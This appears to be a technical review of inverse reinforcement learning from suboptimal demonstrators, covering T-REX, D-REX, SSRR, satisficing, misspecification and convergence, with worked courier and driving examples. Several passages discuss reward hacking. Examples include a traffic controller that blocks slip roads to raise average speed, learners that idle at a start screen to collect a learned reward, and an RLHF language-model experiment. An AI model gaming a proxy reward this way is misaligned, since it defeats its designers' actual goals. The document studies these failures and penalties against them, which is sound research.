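| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

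T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, although it also does badly on Atari with good demonstrations. Each learner's figure comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose that way.

Two of the seven successes were partly luck. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. This was better than the demonstrator's average loss of 15.6 points, but would have been worse than the results of a demonstrator who usually won. In Q\*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true scores of better runs, but the learner still found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

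In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the learner scored zero, while the demonstrations averaged 6,742. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the game's complexity and to a reward that probably extrapolated badly.

T-REX was also tested on three simulated robots that had to run as far as possible. On two of them, it beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. On the third, a four-legged "ant", it beat the best demonstration in the poorest set, covering a distance of 4.9 against 1.6. With a better set, T-REX covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6 and a program that copied the demonstrations covered 26.6.

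The results with human demonstrators come closest to the case of a well-meaning novice. Brown and colleagues used recordings of novices playing five Atari games and ranked the recordings by true score. T-REX far outscored the best novice in three of the games. In the other two, which are maze games like Hero, it scored below the novice average, with 551 against 818 in Ms Pacman and 0 against 1,275 in Montezuma's Revenge.

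Rankings by people are less reliable than true scores. When paid online workers ranked the computer-made demonstrations, they put between 59% and 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers did little better than guessing, its score fell from 586.8 with true-score rankings to 0.03 with the workers' rankings.

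Sometimes demonstrations can be ranked without extra work. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning program had produced them, assuming that later runs are better. The results were mostly similar, but on the ant with better demonstrations the distance fell to 1.3. Recordings of a novice driver's lessons could be ranked the same way, as long as the novice is improving.

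### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, tried to avoid the need for human rankings. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and passes this ranking to T-REX. The extra information is the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise worsens performance.

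For the courier, noise moves the frequency of every route towards one third. Route A's frequency falls below 0.5 and route C's rises above 0.2, so the ranking leads to a reward that is highest for A. If the routes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the learner always takes A and earns 10. If they are worth 0, 10 and 5, random choice earns 5 and the courier earns 4, so the assumption is false, but the learner still always takes A and earns 0.

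D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (two with simulated robots and seven Atari games). The table gives the Atari scores, along with results from a check by Brown and colleagues in which the reward is 1 for every moment the game continues.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,524 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
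| Breakout | 59 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 85.5 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 3.7 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 770 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 524 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 538.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

Policies trained on a reward that used nothing from the demonstrations beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Beating a poor demonstrator in those games is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing, yet D-REX learned to play.

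In Pong, the demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average, while the D-REX learner lost by 9.5. The learned reward led to a policy worse than the demonstrator's, even though the demonstrator was only half-trained and had plenty of room for improvement.

The appendix describes another failure, in which the learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive and the learner sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by hand, adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward.

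### A condition for doing better

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose that the learned reward is R̂(s) = w · φ(s), that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the true reward is R\*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in state s. Then the learned policy π̂ has a higher true return than the demonstrations if

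J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

J(π\*) is the best policy's true return, and J(D) is the demonstrations' average true return. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learned policy in any one feature's discounted total, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute reward error in any state.

For the novice, the left side is 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0. Suppose the learned weights are 0.5 and −0.4 instead of 0.6 and −0.4, so the reward is wrong by at most 0.1 in any state. With γ at 0.9, the second term on the right is 2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0. If reinforcement learning produces a policy with totals of 9.5 and 0.5, compared with the flawless driver's 10 and 0, ε_Φ is 0.5. The right side is then 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5, so the condition holds. The learner's true return is 0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.5.

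Now suppose the learned weight on speed is 0.4, so the largest error is 0.2. The right side becomes 4.5 and the condition fails. The same policy would still have a return of 5.5, so the learner can beat the novice even when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer rules out a worse result. The proof shows that the learner's return is below the best policy's by at most the right side, so here it is at least 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is half the novice's. In general, the learner's return can be below the demonstrator's by at most the amount by which the right side exceeds the left.

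Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ shows that the demonstrator's shortfall per step must be more than twice the worst reward error, with some room left for ε_Φ. The novice falls short by 0.3 per step, so the reward error must be below 0.15 in every state, including states the novice never visits. A poorer demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet for a given error but probably also leads to larger errors.

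Nobody can check the condition in practice, because every quantity in it except γ depends on the true reward or the best policy. The requirement on ε_Φ is also strong, since the learned policy must already resemble the best one.

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings help reduce the error. If each comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, seven comparisons rule out 99% of them. But that calculation assumes random comparisons. Noisy versions of a single clone vary mainly along one line, from the demonstrator's behaviour towards random behaviour, so comparing them probably rules out far fewer wrong rewards.

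### Is more noise worse by the right amount?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that with three runs at increasing noise, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. If the run without noise has a total of 10 and the fully random run has a total of 0, the middle run gets 5 whether its noise level was 50% or 1%. But a driver who acts at random 1% of the time is nearly as good as one who never does.

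Adding noise to well-trained programs in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks produced an S-shaped relationship between noise and performance. The curve's steepness and position depended on the task. A fitted S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship D-REX assumes.

SSRR starts with a policy and a rough reward from AIRL, an adversarial method that builds the policy's action probability into its classifier. It adds varying amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to noise. It then trains a new reward whose total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. A variant of AIRL that adds noise during training makes the rough reward more reliable on bad runs.

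On three simulated robots, policies trained on SSRR's rewards achieved 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average return, and D-REX's policies achieved 1.4 to 1.9 times. For each method, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained the policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward. That choice requires the true reward, so both sets of figures are optimistic. SSRR's correlations with the true reward were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97. For D-REX on the hopper, the paper gives a correlation of 0.80 in its introduction and −0.02 in its results, so the size of SSRR's advantage there is unclear.

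SSRR also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. On average, the robot's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations and had more spin. The robot succeeded on 75% of its strokes, whereas all five demonstrations cleared the net. A policy learned with ordinary AIRL succeeded 20% of the time.

Fitting a better curve doesn't correct the demonstrator's systematic errors. SSRR's rough reward comes from the demonstrator's behaviour, so it is highest for whatever the demonstrator does most. For the courier with the ruined route, that reward's scores would fall as noise increased, even though the true return rises from 4 to 5.

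### Beating each demonstration separately

A learner trained on a reward learned from rankings has a single number to maximise, and it may neglect everything else to do so. In one test, T-REX kept a pole balanced on a cart almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations did. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) avoids learning a reward in the main version of its method. The method assumes that a demonstrator aims for acceptable behaviour ("satisficing") and that what counts as acceptable may differ between demonstrations.

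The designer lists costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation for a lunar lander. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the extra information is that more of each cost is worse. For each cost k, the program compares the learner's run with one demonstration and calculates

max(0, αₖ × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1),

and it adds the results up. The sum is called the subdominance. Suppose α is 1 for both costs, the demonstration's costs are 5 and 5, and the learner's are 3 and 4.5. The first cost contributes nothing, because the learner beats it by more than the margin of 1/α. The second contributes 0.5, because the learner beats it by only half the margin. If the subdominance is zero, the learner's run is better than the demonstration under any weights, so the demonstrator should accept it. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by the margin have no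 further influence, so bad ones drop out without anyone having to label them.

The table gives average true returns on four tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each of the first three. The learned-cost version replaces the designer's list with costs inferred from "acceptable" and "not acceptable" labels.

| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with the listed costs | Subdominance, listed costs | Subdominance, learned costs |
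|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Walker | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 | −269 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 | −487 |

With the listed costs, the subdominance method beat the average demonstration every time, though only slightly with human players. T-REX fell far below the demonstrations in three of the four rows. On Lunar Lander with computer-made demonstrations, T-REX beat the demonstrator when given the listed costs, and the subdominance method fell far below without them. In that game, the designer's knowledge of what to avoid seems to matter more than the algorithm. On the walker, by contrast, the learned costs did best.

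### Stating how far each demonstrator falls short

If demonstrators are equally good but know different things, nobody can rank them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the May 2026 paper with the shortcut portals, handles this case with its stated limits, written ε_k for demonstrator k. To give the limits a fixed scale, it considers only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. A reward r survives if, for every demonstrator,

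(the best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ ε_k.

These conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that satisfy them. The paper measures the remaining uncertainty as the truly best policy's largest shortfall under any reward in that set. If the limits are true, two theorems bound this shortfall.

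One bound covers demonstrators who are collectively close to the best policy. For any mixture of them, the gap is at most the total difference between the mixture's visiting frequencies and the best policy's, plus the mixture's average limit. For example, if the frequencies differ by 0.10 in total and the average limit is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

The other theorem does not need a demonstrator near the best policy. It considers a wrong reward, under which the best policy falls short by more than δ, and a right reward, under which the best policy is optimal. It requires a demonstrator whose shortfall under the right reward is within δ of its stated limit, ε_k, and over whom the best policy's lead is larger under the wrong reward than under the right one. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is the best policy's own shortfall, which is more than δ, plus that lead, which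 is more than ε_k − δ. The sum exceeds ε_k, so the program discards the wrong reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. The theorem therefore requires varied demonstrators whose stated limits are both true and tight.

The grid-world experiments test both situations, with a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator. In the first, the k-th demonstrator knew k of the 20 portals, so the last one was optimal. The gap for the method's chosen reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20, while the gap for maximum entropy IRL fell from 0.594 to 0.330. In the second, the test with one portal per demonstrator, only the new method improved much. In the arithmetic test with a language model, the learned reward preferred the correct answer 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The paper also proves that ranking methods and maximum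 entropy IRL can keep a fixed error in cases where the first theorem's bound is as close to zero as you like.

However, the gap measures how well the best policy does under the learned reward, so it can be small even when the learned policy does badly under the true reward. If the learned rewards for the courier's routes are 0.334, 0.333 and 0.333, route B falls short of route A by only 0.001, but a learner that optimises them always takes A, which may be the ruined route. Neither experiment reports the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward.

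The courier example also shows that the method can backfire even when every limit is exactly right. Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 0, 10 and 5, which scale to 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The usual courier falls short by 0.40. A second courier always takes C and falls short by 0.33, and a third alternates between B and C and falls short by 0.17. The gap is 0.86 with one courier, 0.69 with two and 0.33 with three. From the surviving rewards, the method picks the one that best separates the average courier from random choice. The three couriers take C on 57% of days, so the chosen reward is highest for C. The learner therefore always takes C and earns 5, while the couriers average 5.5.

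If nobody knows the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But the designer of an IRL system usually has no way to score that performance.

### Staying near the demonstrator

A learner can also limit its losses by staying close to the demonstrator. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies policies that optimise a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward that must correlate with it over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy. If the base policy is the demonstrator and the proxy is the learned reward, reward hacking means doing worse than the demonstrator.

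Let r be the correlation, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and the learned reward over the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues scale returns to be averages per step and prove that

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (learned gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Each gain is the new policy's return minus the base policy's. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. This equals C² − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient. A policy that keeps to a random half of the base policy's behaviour has a χ² of 1, and one that keeps to a tenth has a χ² of 9.

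Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a learned gain of 0.9 standard deviations and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If further optimisation raises the learned gain to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the bound falls to (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, or about −0.4. The policy may then have become worse than the demonstrator even though its learned reward rose.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the learned return. In all five environments they tested, optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true return than the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the learner's cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic flowed freely. The table compares no penalty, a penalty on changes in the actions chosen (the usual practice in RLHF) and the χ² penalty on changes in the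 states and actions visited. Higher values are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

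The χ² penalty beat the base policy in every experiment. The penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy in glucose monitoring, because giving a little less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions can guarantee a gain in general. The experimental results are for the best penalty strength, again judged by the true reward. Four of the five proxies were hand-written, so the experiments don't test rewards inferred from demonstrations.

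Whether the theorem helps a learner with a poor demonstrator depends on how well the learned reward correlates with the true reward. In the courier example, if the learned rewards are the logarithms of the route frequencies and the routes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the correlation is 0.998. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 3.4 from always taking A, and the actual gain is 3.5. If the routes are instead worth 0, 10 and 5, the correlation is −0.69. The learned reward is then not a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

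Staying close to the demonstrator still limits the damage in the second case. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that, for any true reward, a policy's return differs from the demonstrator's by at most σ × √χ². The courier's σ is 4.4 when A is ruined. A learner at temperature 0.5 has a χ² of 0.11, so it can lose at most 1.4, and it loses 1.1. Always taking A has a χ² of 1, so it can lose at most 4.4, and it loses 4.

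The same limit applies to gains. If the new policy does anything that the demonstrator never does, χ² is infinite, so a strict penalty rules out new behaviour. A learner under that penalty would miss discoveries like T-REX's trick of luring the enemy off the board in Q\*bert, which no demonstration contained.

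## What happens when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does?

A penalty for straying from the demonstrator's behavior helps only if the learner can come close to that behavior. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same requirement, because it holds only if some mixture of the learner's policies matches the demonstrator's feature totals.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the demonstrator's policy, which it calls misspecification. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction. A humanoid robot has different joints and proportions from the person it copies. Even two robots of the same make differ through wear and manufacturing variation. A small neural network has a similar limit, because it can represent only some of the policies the robot's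 body could carry out. More data and computing don't remove the error this causes.

A learner can perform well even when it can't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) points out that language models trained to predict the next word of human text perform well, although the policy that produced the text probably lies outside any reasonable policy class. How much the mismatch harms performance depends on what the learner does in place of the behaviour it can't reproduce.

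### A star the program cannot collect

Christiano's Arbital article on apprenticeship learning describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the program can't learn to. A classifier that compares the two may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A program trained on that rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

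Some invented numbers show how much reward the program could lose. Suppose the human averages 80 points and collects a star in 50% of games. The program can play for points, averaging 80 with no stars, or chase stars, averaging 5 points and getting a star in 2% of games. The true reward is the number of points, so a program that plays for points does as well as the human. The table shows the results of three ways of using the same demonstrations, with points divided by 100 so that both features lie between 0 and 1.

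| What the program does | Games spent chasing stars | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward "star means human" | 100% | 5 |
| Minimises its larger shortfall on the two features | 65% | 31 |
| Gets as close as possible to the human's feature totals | 2% | 79 |

The middle row shows the solution to Syed and Schapire's game. Playing only for points leaves a shortfall of 0.5 on stars. Chasing stars in 65% of games cuts this to 0.487 and creates an equal shortfall on points, so the program loses 49 points to reduce the stars shortfall by 0.013. This solution puts 97% of the reward weight on stars. The value of their game is never negative if the demonstrator's policy is available to the learner, but here it is −0.487.

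The last row is the mixture that Abbeel and Ng's projection method approaches. This mixture does little harm because chasing stars barely brings the program closer to the human. A program that is better at collecting stars can lose more. For example, if chasing produced a star in 40% of games, this method would chase in 28% of games and average 59 points. Christiano's failure can therefore happen, but its severity depends on the method and how it weighs the features.

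Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a similar failure with no learned reward. A human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot copies the human best by always failing, because the human sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. For example, the KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the human's is ln 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly.

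### An excellent demonstrator can be the wrong model

The courier who takes a ruined route is a bad demonstrator for any learner, while the human who stacks blocks in 3 seconds is an excellent demonstrator except for a robot that needs 10 seconds. A better demonstrator would help the courier's learner but might make things worse for the robot by relying on even more skills that it lacks.

The learner may also lack knowledge that the demonstrator has. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and is worth 1. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and their positions change every time. An expert who knows the positions always earns 2. A learner who doesn't know them sees the expert open each of the three doors equally often, copies this, and earns (2 − 2 −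 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. It could have earned 1 by learning the code.

The learner opens each door exactly as often as the expert, so comparing these frequencies would not reveal the failure. Weihs and colleagues train the learner on the true reward wherever it can't predict the expert's choice, but IRL has no access to the true reward.

A learned reward can help in such cases. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with two doors, where opening one gives a reward of 10 for finding gold and opening the other gives −100 for finding a tiger. Anyone can listen for the tiger first, which gives a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. Ignoring discounting, an imitator that opens doors at random averages −45, while a learner that listens first earns 9 if listening always reveals the right door.

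Vuorio and colleagues infer a reward by assuming that the expert knew something the learner doesn't. The learner then plans for that reward using only what it knows, so it can choose to listen. The expert's behaviour gives no information about the penalty for listening, so the designer has to estimate it. The method also assumes that the expert acts optimally, so it isn't a remedy for a poor demonstrator.

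### Changing the demonstration

Christiano proposes that the human change the demonstration until the program can match it. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human always completes the task but otherwise tries to make the classifier mistake the human for the program. In the video game, the human stops collecting stars. The classifier then trains again and may find another difference, which the human also tries to remove. In the block example, the human could stack slowly.

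Most of the work falls on the human, who has to figure out how the classifier recognizes the demonstration. If the classifier is a weighted sum of features, reading the weights may be enough. For a neural network, the human may have to experiment or get help from other AI systems. Christiano calls the procedure "quite labor-intensive" and hopes that, after training, people would need to check decisions only occasionally.

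The demonstration may also get worse. If the human averages only 70 points without stars, a program that matches the new demonstration also averages 70, although it could have scored 80 on its own.

Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this remedy with IRL in *Learner-aware Teaching*. In their grid worlds, stars were worth 1, pluses 0.9 and dots 0.2. Some learners also had penalties for going near certain cells, and these penalties represented preferences or physical limits. An optimal demonstrator ignored the penalties and went to the stars, while an adapted demonstrator chose behaviour that the learner could follow. The table gives the average true reward of three of the five learners.

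| Learner | Optimal demonstrator | Adapted demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Penalties close to the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Penalties around both stars and pluses | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues also give a formula for the gain from adapting when the learner matches the demonstrator's feature totals as closely as it can. The gain, which is never negative, is the highest true return the learner can achieve minus the return of its closest match to the optimal demonstrator. In the video game, with the human as the demonstrator, the gain is 80 − 78.7, or 1.3 points.

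The demonstrator in the table knew the learner's penalties. In other tests, the demonstrator did not know them at first, but watched what the learner did after each round of teaching and adjusted. The learner then came close to the result it would have reached with a fully informed demonstrator. Tschiatschek and colleagues say that without such feedback, a demonstrator can't generally do better than by ignoring the learner's limits.

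If the demonstrator is a program, it can be trained to adapt to the learner. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained simulated drones to avoid obstacles. The teacher received the distances to the obstacles, while the student had only a camera. Teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, but students that copied them with two standard methods succeeded in only 5% and 8%. When the researchers penalised the teacher for actions that the student couldn't predict, the teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying, and its students succeeded in 46% of flights.

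The same system without the adapted teacher reached 38%, so most of that gain came from other changes. The remaining 8 percentage points could be chance, since each method had only three training runs and the standard deviations were 4 and 11 points. These students also copied actions directly, without a learned reward.

Sometimes the human can't do the task in any way that the program can imitate. Suppose a human can only walk and a robot can only crawl. Both can cross the room, but the classifier can always tell them apart, so the procedure fails to teach the robot to cross, even though it could do so by crawling. Christiano argues that this is in one sense the best the procedure could be expected to do, because the program can't do the task in a human-like way.

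The procedure also assumes that the human always completes the task. A novice who can barely do the task one way is unlikely to find a second way that suits the program, so the procedure works best with a skilled demonstrator.

### Searching for the best policy within reach

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave the demonstrations as they are and ask what a limited learner can achieve. They assume that the true reward is in the reward class and lies between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. Their target is the policy in the learner's class with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the demonstrator over all rewards in the reward class. This policy may not do well under the true reward. In the video game, if the reward class contains both points and stars, the target is the mixture that chases stars in 65% of games.

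Even finding the target can be impractical. One method in the paper needs few demonstrations, but it has to compare every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks. The paper also cites an earlier theorem showing that, without further assumptions, the number of trials can grow exponentially with H, even when the learner can query the demonstrator.

The paper therefore adds a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take any policy the learner might currently have and any reward in the class. In each state the demonstrator visited, find how much the best action would improve on the current policy, and average these improvements. Then find the largest average improvement that a single policy within the learner's reach can make. The difference is what the learner's limits cost, and ε_Π is the largest such difference over all current policies and rewards. With unlimited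 demonstrations,

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H × ε_Π + H² × ε + H × √(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the error of the inner loop, |R| is the number of rewards in the class and n is the number of outer-loop rounds. More computing reduces the last two terms but not the first. With H at 100 and ε_Π at 0.1, the first term is 10, out of a largest possible return of 100. If ε_Π is 1 or more, the bound is useless, because no shortfall can exceed H.

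The condition allows the learner to act differently from the demonstrator as long as it performs about as well. Measures based on actions are stricter. For example, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the probability that a policy departs from the expert's actions at any point in a run, so an equally good alternative counts as a mismatch.

The video game probably fails the condition if the reward class includes a reward for stars, because the best action near a star gains a lot and the program can't learn to take it. A larger reward class is more likely to include the true reward, but also more likely to include a reward like this one.

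The bound applies to a faster kind of IRL that starts practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so the learner searches near the demonstrator's behaviour. This can fail in two ways when the learner cannot do everything the demonstrator does. A robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. It may also bring a peg close to a hole, as the human does, but be unable to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

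Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore propose starting the learner from states that the best policy it can achieve would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest adding recordings from a robot with the same body as the learner, even if it performs poorly. These recordings may be a better source of starting states than those of an excellent demonstrator with a different body, though the reward still comes from the excellent demonstrator.

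One experiment tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator took the top corridor and earned 1.0. A barrier blocked that corridor for the learner, which could earn at most 0.9 by taking the bottom one. The experiment compared three versions of IRL that differed only in where practice runs began, with ten random seeds. The learner failed when runs began at the maze entrance or from the demonstrator's states, but solved the maze when they began from states on the bottom route.

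However, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues took the states on the bottom route from a policy they had already trained to solve the learner's own maze. A designer who could train such a policy would have little need for IRL. The researchers also gave the classifier only the robot's horizontal position, because the two routes differ vertically. With the vertical position, it could have learned to associate the top corridor with the demonstrator, which is the star problem again. Hiding that difference required knowing that the choice of corridor didn't matter.

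In another test, they changed the learner's body. They made the four-legged robot's leg segments 38% larger and shifted its joint ranges by 10 degrees. Learning was faster from states recorded with the new body than from ordinary starting states, but these recordings also came from the best policy they could train for that body.

The experiments did include poorer recordings, made by adding random actions to the demonstrator's policy, but only for learners with the demonstrator's body. Better coverage of the demonstrator's states coincided with better results, except on the simulated humanoid, where changing the starting states had no visible benefit.

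## Does failure of reinforcement learning to converge show that the learned reward is bad?

In the maze experiment, the learner failed or succeeded depending on where its practice runs began. A designer who had seen only the failures might have blamed the learned reward.

There is a reasonable case for blaming the reward. The demonstrations show that somebody can do the task, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works well on similar tasks with hand-written rewards. Only the reward is new, so if training never settles, or settles on poor behaviour, the reward must be bad. By the same reasoning, smooth training suggests that the reward is good.

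### Exact methods converge on any reward

Both inferences fail in the simplest setting, a task with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. There, a method called value iteration finds the best policy. It keeps an estimate of the best return obtainable from each state, and each sweep replaces the estimate for state s with

max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × (average estimate over the states that a leads to)].

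If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10 in any state, then after one sweep with γ at 0.9 they differ by at most 9, because the reward R(s, a) is the same in both calculations and cancels. A sweep leaves the correct values unchanged, so it shrinks the largest error in any other set of estimates by at least a tenth. After 66 sweeps, the largest error has shrunk at least a thousandfold.

This holds for a reward that favours hitting cars, one that favours avoiding them, and one drawn at random. The discount factor does affect the speed, and with γ at 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 688 sweeps. The reward affects how soon the best action in each state becomes clear, because near ties take longer to resolve. Convergence therefore doesn't show that a reward is good, and failure to converge doesn't show that it is bad here, because with bounded rewards that happens only if the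 program has a bug.

Larger systems estimate values from samples with neural networks and lose this guarantee, so training can fail because of the reward or because of the algorithm. Convergence is also harder to define. A training curve flattens when the policy stops improving, which can happen far below the best attainable score, and that score is unknown for a newly learned reward.

### The proof step that needs a well-trained policy

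Abbeel and Ng's proof contains a useful reference point. They assume that the inner loop returns the optimal policy for every reward, but the proof uses less than that. Write μ̄ for the feature totals of the mixture built so far, μE for the demonstrator's, and w = μE − μ̄ for the weights that the projection method uses next. The new policy's totals μ must satisfy

w · μ ≥ w · μE.

The inequality requires the new policy to score at least as well as the demonstrator on the current reward. An optimal policy always does so if some mixture of the learner's policies can match the demonstrator's totals. The proof uses the inequality to show that mixing in the new policy brings the totals closer to the demonstrator's by a guaranteed proportion, and no step requires the new policy to outscore the demonstrator.

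In the two-feature driving example, the first policy has totals of 0 for sensible speed and 10 for tailgating, and the novice has 7 and 3, so the weights are 7 and −7. Under this reward, the first policy scores −70, the novice 28 and the flawless driver 70. Suppose the inner loop trains badly and returns a policy with totals of 4 and 6, which scores −14. This beats the first policy, so the outer loop moves to the new policy and changes the weights to 3 and −3. If the inner loop returns the same policy again, the mixture can't move, so the weights stay at 3 and −3.

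The stalled learner has a true return of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, while the novice has 3.0. But the best policy for the reward on which the learner stalled is the flawless driver, which has a true return of 6.0. In this case, faulty training alone keeps the loop from converging and makes the learner do worse than a poor demonstrator.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) warned in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that the performance of existing methods can drop significantly if the inner reinforcement learning loop doesn't reach the optimum. Syed and Schapire had shown that falling short of the optimum does little harm when the shortfall is small and known, but in a large task nobody knows the shortfall. Ho and colleagues' method drops the inner loop. It finds the cost function on which the current policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, improves the policy slightly on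 that cost, and repeats.

One of their tests isolates the effect of the algorithm. An agent had to catch some moving targets and avoid others, and two versions of the method used the same class of cost functions. The version that limited how far each update could move the policy imitated the demonstrator almost perfectly, while the version that took plain gradient steps lagged far behind. A designer who had tried only plain gradient steps could easily have blamed the cost functions.

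### Comparing scores with the demonstrator

A designer can also use the inequality in the proof as a test outside the loops, by adding up the learned reward over the recorded demonstrations and comparing the total with the trained policy's score on the same reward. The demonstrations' total is attainable, at least for something with the demonstrator's abilities.

In the courier example, the learned rewards are −0.69 for route A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C, so the courier's average reward is −1.03. The table shows two learners that have each settled on a single route.

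| Learner always takes | Learned reward (courier: −1.03) | True return if A, B, C are worth 10, 5, 0 (courier: 6.5) | True return if they are worth 0, 10, 5 (courier: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 10 | 0 |
| C | −1.61 | 0 | 5 |

The learner that always takes C scores below the courier on the learned reward, so reinforcement learning has failed to do even as well as copying the courier. If the routes are worth 10, 5 and 0, better training would fix the poor result.

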